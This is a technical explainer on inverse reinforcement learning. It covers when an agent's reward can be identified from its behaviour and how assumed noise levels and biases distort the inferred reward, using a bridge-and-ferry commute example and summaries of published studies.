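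Skalse and Abate show that an inferred reward may not transfer to other environments. If the transition probabilities change anywhere, or γ changes in an environment where actions have different effects, two rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well may imply different optimal policies. Even when the change is tiny, the disagreement can be as large as their measure of distance between rewards allows, because the old data don't limit the size of the hidden part of the reward. If the ferry has never gone to X, the reward for a ferry trip to X could be a billion. If one ferry in a million now ended up in X, the average reward of a ferry trip would rise by 1,000. A small change would matter far less if an observer knew that no reward exceeds 10, but that limit can't be learned from the log.

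### A second environment

An observer who also sees the agent in the new environment is much better placed. Return to the version in which rewards belong to states and actions, and write b and f for the payoffs of the bridge and ferry crossings and x and y for those of the towns. Before the engineers swap the destinations, the log-odds of the bridge, the logarithm of the ratio of bridge trips to ferry trips, equal

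(b − f) + (x − y) = 1

After the swap the bridge leads to Y, and the log-odds are (b − f) − (x − y). If the bridge's share falls to 26.9%, the log-odds are −1. Adding the two equations then gives b − f = 0, and subtracting them gives x − y = 1, so the agent prefers X to Y by 1 and is indifferent between the crossings. If the share stays at 73.1%, the agent prefers the bridge itself by 1 and is indifferent between the towns. A share of 50% would mean that it prefers both the bridge and X by 0.5.

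The same calculation works in general. The theorem expresses the reward in terms of the values v₁ in the first environment and, separately, in terms of v₂ in the second. Since the agent has one reward, the two expressions must be equal, and the reward cancels:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = (1/β) log [π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)]

Each action in each state gives one such linear equation, and there are 2n unknown values. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. Cao and colleagues prove that if it is the only one, the observer can either recover the reward up to that constant or discover that no single reward fits both policies. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a check that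 a computer can run. The matrix of coefficients must have rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. For three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

The swap at the junction fails this test. Counting the finished day as a fourth state, there are five combinations of state and action, so at most five equations, and the test requires seven. The swap determines the difference in reward between the two crossings and between the two towns, but not how the crossings compare with the towns. An agent that gets 0 from either crossing, 2 from X and 1 from Y behaves the same before and after the swap as one that gets 2 from either crossing, 0 from X and −1 from Y, because every trip includes exactly one crossing and one town. Their behaviour would differ if fog turned the ferry back one morning in ten and the agent then chose again. The first agent would take the bridge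 70.4% of the time, and the second only 65.9%, because the second gets the reward for an extra crossing whenever the ferry turns back.

As before, some predictions depend on only part of the reward. If the engineers sent both crossings to X, only b − f would matter, and the two logs already determine it. Rolland and colleagues give a general condition under which data from two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third, even though several rewards still fit the data.

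Two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can play the same role as two environments. An agent receives the crossing's reward immediately and the town's reward one step later, so the log-odds of the bridge are (b − f) + γ(x − y). If the agents care only about the towns, one with γ = 0.9 takes the bridge 71.1% of the time and one with γ = 0.5 takes it 62.2% of the time. If they care only about the crossings, they take the bridge equally often. Different discount factors identify the whole reward, up to a constant, only if actions have sufficiently varied effects on where the agent goes next. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition for this.

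A deadline can have a similar effect within one environment. If a curfew ends the trip as soon as the agent lands, it collects nothing in town, so its choice depends only on the crossings. An agent with a fixed number of steps left plans over fewer steps as the end approaches, and the change in its behaviour lets an observer separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this behaviour identifies an unchanging reward up to a constant under fairly mild conditions, provided that the observer knows what the agent receives at the end. For example, a deadline d + 1 steps away is enough if actions have deterministic outcomes, the agent can stay where it starts, and it can reach any state within d steps. However, the observer must see many complete runs, because the policy is different at every step.

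A second environment helps little in practice if it barely differs from the first. Suppose the engineers swap the destinations on only one morning in ten, without warning. The log-odds then change by 0.2 × (x − y) instead of 2 × (x − y), so any error in measuring them has ten times the effect on the estimate of x − y. With 1,000 mornings in each environment, the standard error of x − y is about 0.05 after a complete swap and 0.49 after the partial one. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that the linear equations need to be well conditioned as well as solvable.

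Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather or the stock market. If the agent gains 5 units of happiness on every sunny morning, whichever crossing it takes, the observer can't learn this from its choices. Missing this doesn't affect predictions about the commute, but it would matter to someone advising the agent on whether to move to a sunnier city.

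### Assumptions in place of a second environment

Often there is only one environment, and the observer has to fill in the missing numbers with assumptions. Economists usually do this with the known reward of an anchor action, as GenPQR does. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces the classical result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If the anchor's reward in state s is g(s), the theorem gives

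v(s) = g(s) − (1/β) log π(anchor | s) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, anchor) × v(s′)

This gives one equation for each unknown value, and because γ is less than 1, the system has exactly one solution. The values then determine every other reward.

Anchors are most believable when one option is to do nothing. In an example from *Deep PQR* (2020), a firm that stays out of a market typically earns nothing there. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that fixing the reward of one action and requiring each state's rewards to add up to zero are both special cases of fixing the average reward under a chosen policy.

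At the junction, setting an anchor is close to assuming the answer. The agent has only one action in each town, so the anchor there has to be the town's own payoff. If the observer sets both towns and the ferry to 0, the inferred reward for the bridge is 1. This reward function fits the log perfectly but fails after the swap, just as the log-probability reward did. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) points out that, without further restrictions, no data can refute an assumed zero like this. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), such zeros also bias predictions about a change in the discount factor. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that any anchor with any value is enough if the goal is only to reproduce the agent's present behaviour.

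Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. This forces b = f, so the original log alone gives x − y = 1. The prediction after the swap is right for an agent that cares about towns but wrong for one that likes the view from the bridge. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data, because there is an equation for every action but only one unknown per state. In larger problems, many policies therefore fit no state-only reward.

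Even when such a reward exists, the observer may not be able to identify it from the log. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if there is a state from which the agent can go to either, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. A commuter who alternates between home and one of several offices does not meet this condition, because home is never an alternative to an office. Adding c to the reward at home and subtracting c/γ from the reward at every office leaves the commuter's behaviour unchanged.

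Observers can also prefer simple rewards. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) studied agents with a deadline whose reward may change at any step. This makes the ambiguity worse, since each state now has a free number at each step. One remedy is to choose the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as one constant reward explains the behaviour before starting another. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The other remedy is to choose a reward that combines as few features as possible, a harder problem that they solve approximately. Both preferences are reasonable when rewards really are stable or simple. If an agent's tastes drift a little every day, the first preference is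 wrong, but the algorithm would still return the reward with the fewest sudden changes.

### Letting the observer choose

An observer who can redesign the environment can create informative changes instead of waiting for them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in their units or zero point, so a perfect maximiser would act the same way under either one in every environment. Others imply different behaviour only in environments the observer hasn't tried, so experiments in those environments can tell them apart.

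The proof is a procedure for an observer who has complete control over the transitions and watches an agent that maximises reward perfectly, where the reward depends only on the state. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One experiment can test every pair at once, so with d states, a knockout tournament finds the best state in about log₂ d experiments. A similar tournament finds the worst.

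In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying for certain and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose X is the best state, with a reward of 2, and a swamp is the worst, with a reward of 0. An agent in Y, where the reward is 1, takes the gamble only if the chance of reaching X is above one half, so Y's reward must be halfway between the other two. Each experiment halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so ten experiments are enough to estimate each state's reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the worst and best rewards.

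This shows that even an agent that never errs can reveal the relative sizes of its rewards, not just their order, if someone offers it the right gambles. Its choices can't reveal the scale of those rewards, but a soft-optimal agent's choices can if β is known, because its error rate depends on the scale.

Real experimenters can't put an agent in any environment they like. When they must choose from a list, the same study recommends always picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. This greedy rule needs more experiments than the best possible plan by only a logarithmic factor. The study tested the approach on simulated 10 × 10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. It tried a standard method with several settings on each of 100 randomly generated mazes. Even the best result from watching a single maze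 misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5 on average.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to soft-optimal agents and limited data. For each available environment, their method estimates how strongly the agent's behaviour would respond to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It cycles through all the environments at first, then requests each new demonstration from the one expected to be most informative. They prove that the worst loss from acting on the inferred reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the initial rounds, this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. For other environments, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove, because those environments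 may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal.

In one test, Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 mazes with three goal squares. Choosing mazes actively, without the initial round, achieved the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose unsolvable mazes, in which walls block every goal. A soft-optimal agent wanders at random in such a maze, from which the observer can infer that the squares it can reach are all worth the same.

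In another test, a reward inferred from a single environment transferred poorly to new ones. The researchers inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations in random environments that differed from each other to varying degrees, then planned with those rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss averaged 0.126 with active selection and 0.196 when the method took the environments in turn. IRL from a single environment averaged 0.244, worse than behavioural cloning at 0.200. When the training environments were all equivalent, active selection had no advantage, and imitation was competitive with IRL. These were small simulated problems in which the agent was soft-optimal and the observer knew β, so they show what active selection can do under favourable conditions.

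### Reward sets without an optimal demonstrator

All of these results depend on knowing exactly how the agent errs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption. The observer watches several imperfect agents that share a reward, and knows a limit ε for each one on how much reward it loses compared with the best policy. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which no agent exceeds its limit.

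If each morning at the junction counts as a return to the same state, and the payoffs are scaled to be non-negative and sum to 1, the true payoffs are 2/3 and 1/3, a gap of 0.333. An agent that takes the bridge on 73% of mornings loses 0.27 times the gap if the bridge is better, and 0.73 times the gap if the ferry is. If its loss is at most 0.1, the bridge's payoff can exceed the ferry's by up to 0.370 or fall short of it by up to 0.137. A second agent that takes the bridge on 95% of mornings and loses at most 0.02 reduces the possible shortfall to 0.021, while the upper limit stays at 0.370. The observer can then be nearly sure, without assuming a softmax, that always taking the bridge is best or very close to it, even though neither agent always does.

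Kim and colleagues prove that adding an agent never enlarges the feasible set, and makes it strictly smaller if the agent does enough that the others never did and its limit is tight enough. They also give two guarantees about how closely the set matches the rewards that make the best policy optimal. One applies when some mixture of the agents comes close to the best policy. The other applies even if no agent is close, as long as the agents vary enough that every seriously wrong reward would push at least one of them over its limit. They construct cases where maximum entropy IRL keeps a fixed error while their bound becomes arbitrarily small, but they don't show that such cases are common.

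In the example, the method only narrows the gap to between −0.021 and 0.370, whereas a softmax with a known β would give one number. Equal payoffs always remain in the set, as they did under perfect optimality, so Kim and colleagues have to add further constraints to exclude them. The observer also needs to get the limits right. If the first agent's declared limit were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the largest possible gap would be 0.185, and the set would exclude the true reward.

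## How the amount of noise affects the inference

We can't learn anything about the payoffs in two towns from a commuter who chooses between them by tossing a coin. If the commuter always chooses the town with the larger payoff, we can learn which payoff is larger but not by how much. We can best estimate the difference when the amount of noise is between these extremes, and a short calculation gives the most informative level.

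### The most informative amount of noise

Fisher information measures how much a typical observation narrows down an unknown quantity. It is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood. Suppose the observer knows β and wants to estimate the payoff gap d between the bridge and the ferry. Under the softmax, the agent takes the bridge with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). A bridge trip contributes a slope of β(1 − p), and a ferry trip a slope of −βp. The average slope is zero, so the variance is

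p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

Every independent choice adds this amount, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one over the square root of the total. For a true gap of 1, the figures are:

| β | Bridge share | Information per choice | Mornings needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.44 | 230 |
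| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

(The last figure is only a rough guide, since 22,000 mornings would contain about one ferry trip.)

The factor β² reflects how strongly the agent's choices respond to the gap. With β = 0.5, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 raises the bridge's share only from 62.2% to 73.1%, and the observer needs many mornings to tell such similar shares apart. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the choice, which is close to zero when the agent nearly always makes the same choice. With β = 10, the agent takes the ferry about once in 22,000 mornings if the gap is 1 and once in 485 million if the gap is 2, so a log of 1,000 bridge trips fits both gaps almost equally well.

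The information peaks when β times the gap is about 2.4, where the agent errs on roughly one choice in 12. The best β therefore depends on the gap, and would be 24 for a gap of 0.1. Because gaps differ between choices in a larger problem, no single level of noise is ideal for all of them.

All of this applies to estimating the size of the gap, but less noise is always better for finding out which town pays more. In the two-hypothesis example, where the gap is either 1 or −1, a bridge trip multiplies the odds in favour of X by e if β = 1, but by about 22,000 if β = 10. If the agent is nearly perfect, a single trip is enough to settle the ranking, though even a thousand more would provide little information about the size of the gap.

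Villin and colleagues make the corresponding calculation for a full MDP, where the information is a matrix because the reward has many parameters. The information is zero for changes to the reward that amount to potential shaping and for changes to the rewards of unreachable states, so no level of noise resolves those ambiguities.

### Close decisions without noisy choices

Well-chosen gambles can reveal how much an agent that never errs values each state, and so can everyday decisions if some of them are close. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a decision maker who lacks full information. Its example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose that treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. (Only the ratio of the two losses affects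 the decision, so they can be scaled to sum to 1.) If the patient's records imply a probability q of a heart attack, the expected loss is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without it, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. An observer who knows q for each patient can estimate c by looking for the probability at which the doctor's decision switches.

If every test were conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1, and all competent doctors would make the same decisions whatever their c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then estimate c reliably, even from unlimited decisions. When some cases are close, the observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

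log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Halving the error takes only twice as many decisions, compared with four times as many for softmax choices, because the doctor's threshold is perfectly sharp.

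The same method would work on a commuter who never errs, if the bridge toll changed daily and the observer knew how much each toll reduced the commuter's reward. The commuter would switch to the ferry when that reduction exceeded the payoff gap.

Laidlaw and Russell also allow for a doctor who uses only part of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses, a bound of the same form holds. If not, the number of decisions the observer needs to see grows with 1/ε². Both results assume that the observer knows how likely each kind of patient is to be ill and that the doctor minimises expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people's decisions may not follow expected utility.

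### Why choices cannot separate β from the scale of the reward

In the table above, the observer knows β. In a softmax policy, β appears only as a multiplier of the Q-values. If every reward doubles and β halves, every Q-value doubles and β × Q stays the same, so the policy doesn't change. For a soft-optimal agent, the same change doubles both the reward and the entropy bonus, so the best policy stays the same.

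At the junction, the agent takes the bridge 73.1% of the time if the payoffs are 2 and 1 with β = 1, 4 and 2 with β = 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.1 with β = 10. In each case, β times the gap between the payoffs is 1. We can estimate this product more precisely by recording more mornings, but we can't separate β from the gap. Observing the agent in a second environment doesn't separate them either if β is the same in both. This ambiguity is in addition to the one from potential shaping, which leaves one number undetermined for each state.

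The scale of the reward often makes no difference, because the product of β and the reward is enough to predict the agent's choices and find the best policy. This product also gives the rate at which the agent trades one thing for another. If an extra minute of travel lowers β times the reward by 0.1, and an extra krone lowers it by 0.05, then a minute is worth 2 kroner to the agent for any β. Transport planners call this rate the value of time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, adds the condition that time and cost must be exogenous, meaning unrelated to influences on the choice that the model leaves out.

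The scale of the reward does matter when we compare agents. Suppose a second commuter takes the bridge on 88.1% of mornings. This commuter may care twice as much as the first about reaching X, or may care equally and choose more carefully. If the city has one bridge pass to give away, we can't tell from the logs which commuter would gain more from it.

The amount of noise also matters when an observer combines different kinds of data. Suppose the first commuter also answers written questions about the two towns and prefers X in 95.3% of the answers. If β = 1 for both kinds of data, the trips imply a payoff gap of 1 and the answers imply a gap of 3. The two estimates agree if β is three times as high for the answers as for the trips, which is plausible if answering a questionnaire is easier than choosing a town during a morning commute. But an observer who uses the same β for both will estimate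 a gap that fits neither.

### Assuming the wrong β

A wrong β is harmless if the inferred reward can be rescaled to compensate. An observer who assumes β = 5 for the commuter will estimate the gap at 0.2 instead of 1 and still predict a bridge share of 73.1%. A wrong β causes errors when something else fixes the scale, such as a prior or a limit on the size of rewards.

Suppose that the true payoffs are 1 and 0, and the observer requires the squares of the two payoffs to add up to 1. If the observer assumes that β is 5, the gap must again be 0.2, so the inferred payoffs could be 0.8 and 0.6. The observer would conclude that the towns are almost equally good. If the observer assumes that β is 0.5, the gap should be 2, but the largest gap the constraint allows is 1.41, with payoffs of 0.71 and −0.71. The observer would still infer that the agent prefers X, but would overestimate how strongly.

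Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested the effect of a wrong β under a constraint of this kind. A simulated person crossed a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles. The reward gave each of four colours a value, and the squares of the values added up to 1. The observer learned from five pieces of feedback, which were demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or "e-stops", where the person chooses when to halt a robot.

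The experiment compared three ways to set β. The first always assumed β = 1, the second used the true value, and the third estimated β in a calibration phase. In that phase, the person gave five pieces of feedback for each of four rewards the observer already knew. The experiment measured regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that a planner loses by using the inferred reward.

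When the person was much noisier than the default of β = 1 implies, assuming the default led to significantly higher regret than calibrating β, which did about as well as knowing the true β. When the person was less noisy, the default did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it if a good estimate is unavailable.

The reason is that an observer who assumes too high a β reads too much into mistakes and can become confident of something false. Suppose the observer starts with odds of 10 to 1 that X pays 1 more than Y, rather than 1 less, and then sees a single ferry trip. With the correct β of 1, the odds fall to 3.7 to 1 and still favour X. With an assumed β of 5, the trip counts as evidence of 148 to 1 for Y, and the odds become 15 to 1 that Y is better. With an assumed β of 0.1, the odds fall only to 9 to 1, so an observer who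 assumes too little rationality learns slowly.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a choice earns less than the best available option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β × loss), so the true reward becomes exponentially less plausible as the assumed β rises. They also argue that underestimating β is safe when the person never errs, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood for any assumed β. Their proof omits the softmax denominator, which varies between rewards, and the claim doesn't hold in general. For example, if every choice in the log is the bridge, a gap of 2 has a higher likelihood than a true gap of 1 for any finite positive β. At the junction, the observer would still rank the towns correctly.

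A different noise model can limit how much one unlikely choice distorts the inference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model by Christiano and colleagues in which a person follows the softmax 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. The chance of a ferry trip then never falls below 5%. With an assumed β of 5, the single ferry trip counts as evidence of 17 to 1 instead of 148 to 1, and the observer favours Y by only 1.7 to 1.

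*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test of its method, QVIRL, in gridworlds. The researchers chose four values of β that produced distinct expert behaviour, from random to optimal. For each kind of expert, they ran QVIRL with each of the four values as the assumed β, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They measured the difference between the expert's and the learner's probabilities of choosing the truly best action.

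*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that assuming a β below the true value worked best when there were few demonstrations. A low β gives each demonstration less weight relative to the prior, which helps when a few slips could dominate the data. With more demonstrations, the slips average out, and the true β explained the behaviour better. Slight underestimates still seemed preferable to overestimates.

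Neither experiment shows that underestimating β is always the safer mistake. Suppose that the true β and the true reward gap are both 1, and someone must decide whether the agent should pay a bridge toll, measured in units of reward. An observer who assumes β = 5 estimates the gap at 0.2 and wrongly refuses a toll of 0.5. One who assumes β = 0.5 estimates it at 2 and wrongly pays a toll of 1.5. Each mistake loses 0.5 units of reward. An appendix to the 2022 version of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that underestimating β left regret low but made the inferred reward values less accurate. That matters if the reward will be used for more than planning in the same world.

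Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration with seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward, the observer estimated β from the data for the other four. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved the inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were close to optimal. The study was small, and it depended on people adopting a reward that the experimenters gave them, which Ghosal and colleagues concede may be difficult outside the laboratory.

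Even a calibrated β only summarises how someone errs. In another simulation, the person was both short-sighted and too focused on the largest single reward. The average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a calibrated β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases (standard errors were about 0.1). Calibration did not improve the result for a person who was too optimistic about outcomes.

### Noise that varies between people, states and tasks

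Data often come from several people, some more careful than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each person a separate β and a personal error in how they perceive the reward, but assumes that everyone shares the same true reward. If two commuters have the same payoff gap and take the bridge on 73.1% and 95.3% of mornings, their log-odds are 1 and 3, so the second has three times the β of the first, though the actual values of β remain unknown.

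The algorithm is a version of maximum entropy IRL that weights the mismatch in each person's feature counts by that person's β, so careless people have less influence. It lowers a person's β when the model's policy would earn more than the person did, measured by the reward the person seems to perceive, and raises it when the policy would earn less. This method relies on people sharing the same reward. If the second commuter cares three times as much about reaching X, the algorithm will mistake that stronger preference for more careful behaviour.

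A single agent's noise can also vary from state to state. Suppose a commuter takes the bridge rather than the ferry on 88.1% of dry mornings and 62.2% of wet ones. Rain may have cut the payoff gap from 2 to 0.5 while β stayed at 1, or the gap may have stayed at 1 while β fell from 2 to 0.5 because the commuter was hurrying. If β can take any positive value in each state, the observer can learn only which of two actions is better, as with a perfect maximiser. With three actions, the observer can also compare the gaps between them. If a tunnel is available too, the observer may be able to tell from the shares that the ferry beats the tunnel by twice as much as the bridge beats the ferry, whatever β is that day.

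*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a weighted sum of the state's features, as the reward often is. The model multiplies each state's reward by its β, so the two can't be told apart from one person's behaviour. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who have the same reward but are careless in different states. In a small gridworld with simulated agents, the method recovered both sets of weights, but Lerner did not complete the planned experiments on human data.

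*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method that imitates behaviour without inferring a reward. It replaces β with an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1. For discrete actions, it assumes that a person follows the ideal policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. Expertise depends on which skills a state requires and how good the person is at each, so it can vary across both people and states.

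This model has its own version of the scale problem. If someone takes the bridge on 80% of mornings, the ideal policy may be to do exactly that, with the person following it perfectly. Or the ideal policy may be to take the bridge every time, with the person at ρ = 0.6, since 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out such alternatives if the skills each state demands are known and overlap enough between states. Lowering everyone's expertise at the junction would then also change the predictions for other states, which can be checked against the data. A false explanation is less likely to fit everyone when the data cover more people. On tasks including robot control and chess endgames, the method outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. This is evidence that modelling expertise improves imitation, but the comparison didn't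 test whether the expertise estimates are right.

Calibration is the alternative when only one person is available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that β can't be identified without a known reward to calibrate against, and describes work in which β depends on both the question and the person answering it. An observer who calibrates has to assume that people are as careful in the calibration task as in the real one. Ghosal and colleagues used simulations to test a related assumption, that the fitted β stays the same when the reward changes. It was nearly constant for short-sighted agents but varied more for over-optimistic ones.

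The amount of noise also affects which kind of feedback an observer should ask for. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high, and less informative when it was low. A person giving a demonstration can choose any possible action, and a very noisy person will often choose one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison offers only two options, which the observer can select so that either answer is useful. When the simulated person had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, an observer who assumed 1 for both often asked for the wrong kind of feedback. Using the correct values to choose the questions made the inferred reward much more accurate, so in this case underestimating β for comparisons also did harm.

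## When mistakes follow a pattern

An observer who assumes the wrong β still ranks the two towns correctly if the log is long enough. Mistakes that always favour the same town are more dangerous because they can reverse the ranking.

Suppose the ferry reaches Y at once, but the road beyond the bridge is long, so the agent gets to X one step later. The rewards are still 1 at Y and 2 at X, so the ferry's Q-value is 1 and the bridge's is 2γ. A patient agent with γ = 0.9 values the bridge at 1.8. A short-sighted agent with γ = 0.3 values it at 0.6 and, with β = 1, takes it on only 40.1% of mornings.

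Suppose that the observer knows β and Y's payoff but assumes that γ is 0.9. The log-odds of the bridge are −0.4, so the observer solves 0.9x − 1 = −0.4 and concludes that X's payoff is 0.67, less than Y's. More data only narrows the confidence interval around this wrong estimate. The 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.81 after 1,000 mornings and from 0.65 to 0.68 after 100,000, and neither contains the true value of 2.

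If the agent's misjudgements are random, so that it overrates the bridge one morning and underrates it the next, and they have the distribution that the softmax assumes, a longer log brings the estimate closer to the truth. The short-sighted agent, however, underrates the bridge every morning, and an observer who models only noise can explain this only as a weaker liking for X. An observer who knew that γ was 0.3 would recover the payoff of 2 from the same log.

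*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Psychologists have described many biases, some of them only in words. To compare their effects on IRL, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) expresses eight departures from perfect rationality as changes to parts of the Bellman equation.

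| Part of the equation | Bias | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Averages over the actions, with softmax weights |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescales |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Feels a gain r as log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size as −c log(1 + r) |
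| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal | Pursues the largest single reward instead of the total |
| Discounting | Low γ | Discounts the future too heavily |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Ignores everything more than h steps away |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

(The Boltzmann agent here allows for its own future noise when it computes values, unlike the Boltzmann-rational agent defined earlier.)

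Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. Chan and colleagues simulated all the agents, since a real person's true reward isn't available to check an inference against. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.99. Every action could lead to either of two states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, so approximation could not have caused any errors.

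The score was the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer finally assigns to the true reward. An observer who starts with 64 equally likely rewards and learns nothing scores log 64, or about 4.16.

In the first set of tests, the observer knew the agent's bias and its exact strength. Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which 30 steps of biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than 30 steps of rational behaviour, although Chan and colleagues had expected the rational agent to be the most informative. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Any n below 1 is the opposite of an illusion of control, since the agent treats likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally likely.

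These comparisons used the best strength for each bias, chosen after the results were known. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the biased agents were less informative than the rational one. So the experiment shows that a bias can help an observer who understands it, but gives little evidence about how often real biases help.

At the junction, a bias can help the observer infer the reward. Consider two agents that never err at random, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.3, and suppose the observer knows that the reward at X is 2 but not whether the reward at Y is 0.5 or 1. The patient agent values the bridge at 1.8 and takes it in both cases, so the observer can't learn Y's reward from its choice. The short-sighted agent values the bridge at 0.6, so it takes the bridge if Y's reward is 0.5 and the ferry if it is 1, and the observer can tell which from one trip. But if the candidates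 for Y's reward were 1 and 3, the observer could tell them apart from the patient agent's choice, while the short-sighted agent would take the ferry either way. Short-sightedness lowers the reward at Y above which the agent takes the ferry, which helps only if the new threshold falls between the rewards the observer is trying to tell apart.

Chan and colleagues found the same thing in a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the ice and two rewarded squares. The rational agent detoured around the hole to reach a square worth 4, whether the other square was worth 0 or 1. An agent that looked only five steps ahead went to the nearer, smaller reward whenever that reward was above zero.

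The most one-sided result came from a simulation in which a driver had to merge into traffic. The four candidate rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing. Its log loss was 1.383, compared with log 4 = 1.386 for learning nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and the log loss fell to 0.690, about half the original uncertainty. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to behave short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though swerving off a real road would be dangerous.

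They also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. In some MDPs, a rational agent behaves identically under every candidate reward, while an irrational agent behaves differently under each one. The irrational agent in the general proof is contrived, but Boltzmann noise has the same effect in problems with one state and two actions, such as the original junction.

### Treating a bias as noise

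All of this assumes that the observer knows the bias. In the second set of tests, the agents kept their biases but the observer treated every agent as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This raised the log loss by much more than the difference between any two correctly modelled biases. In some cases the log loss was higher than the prior's, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

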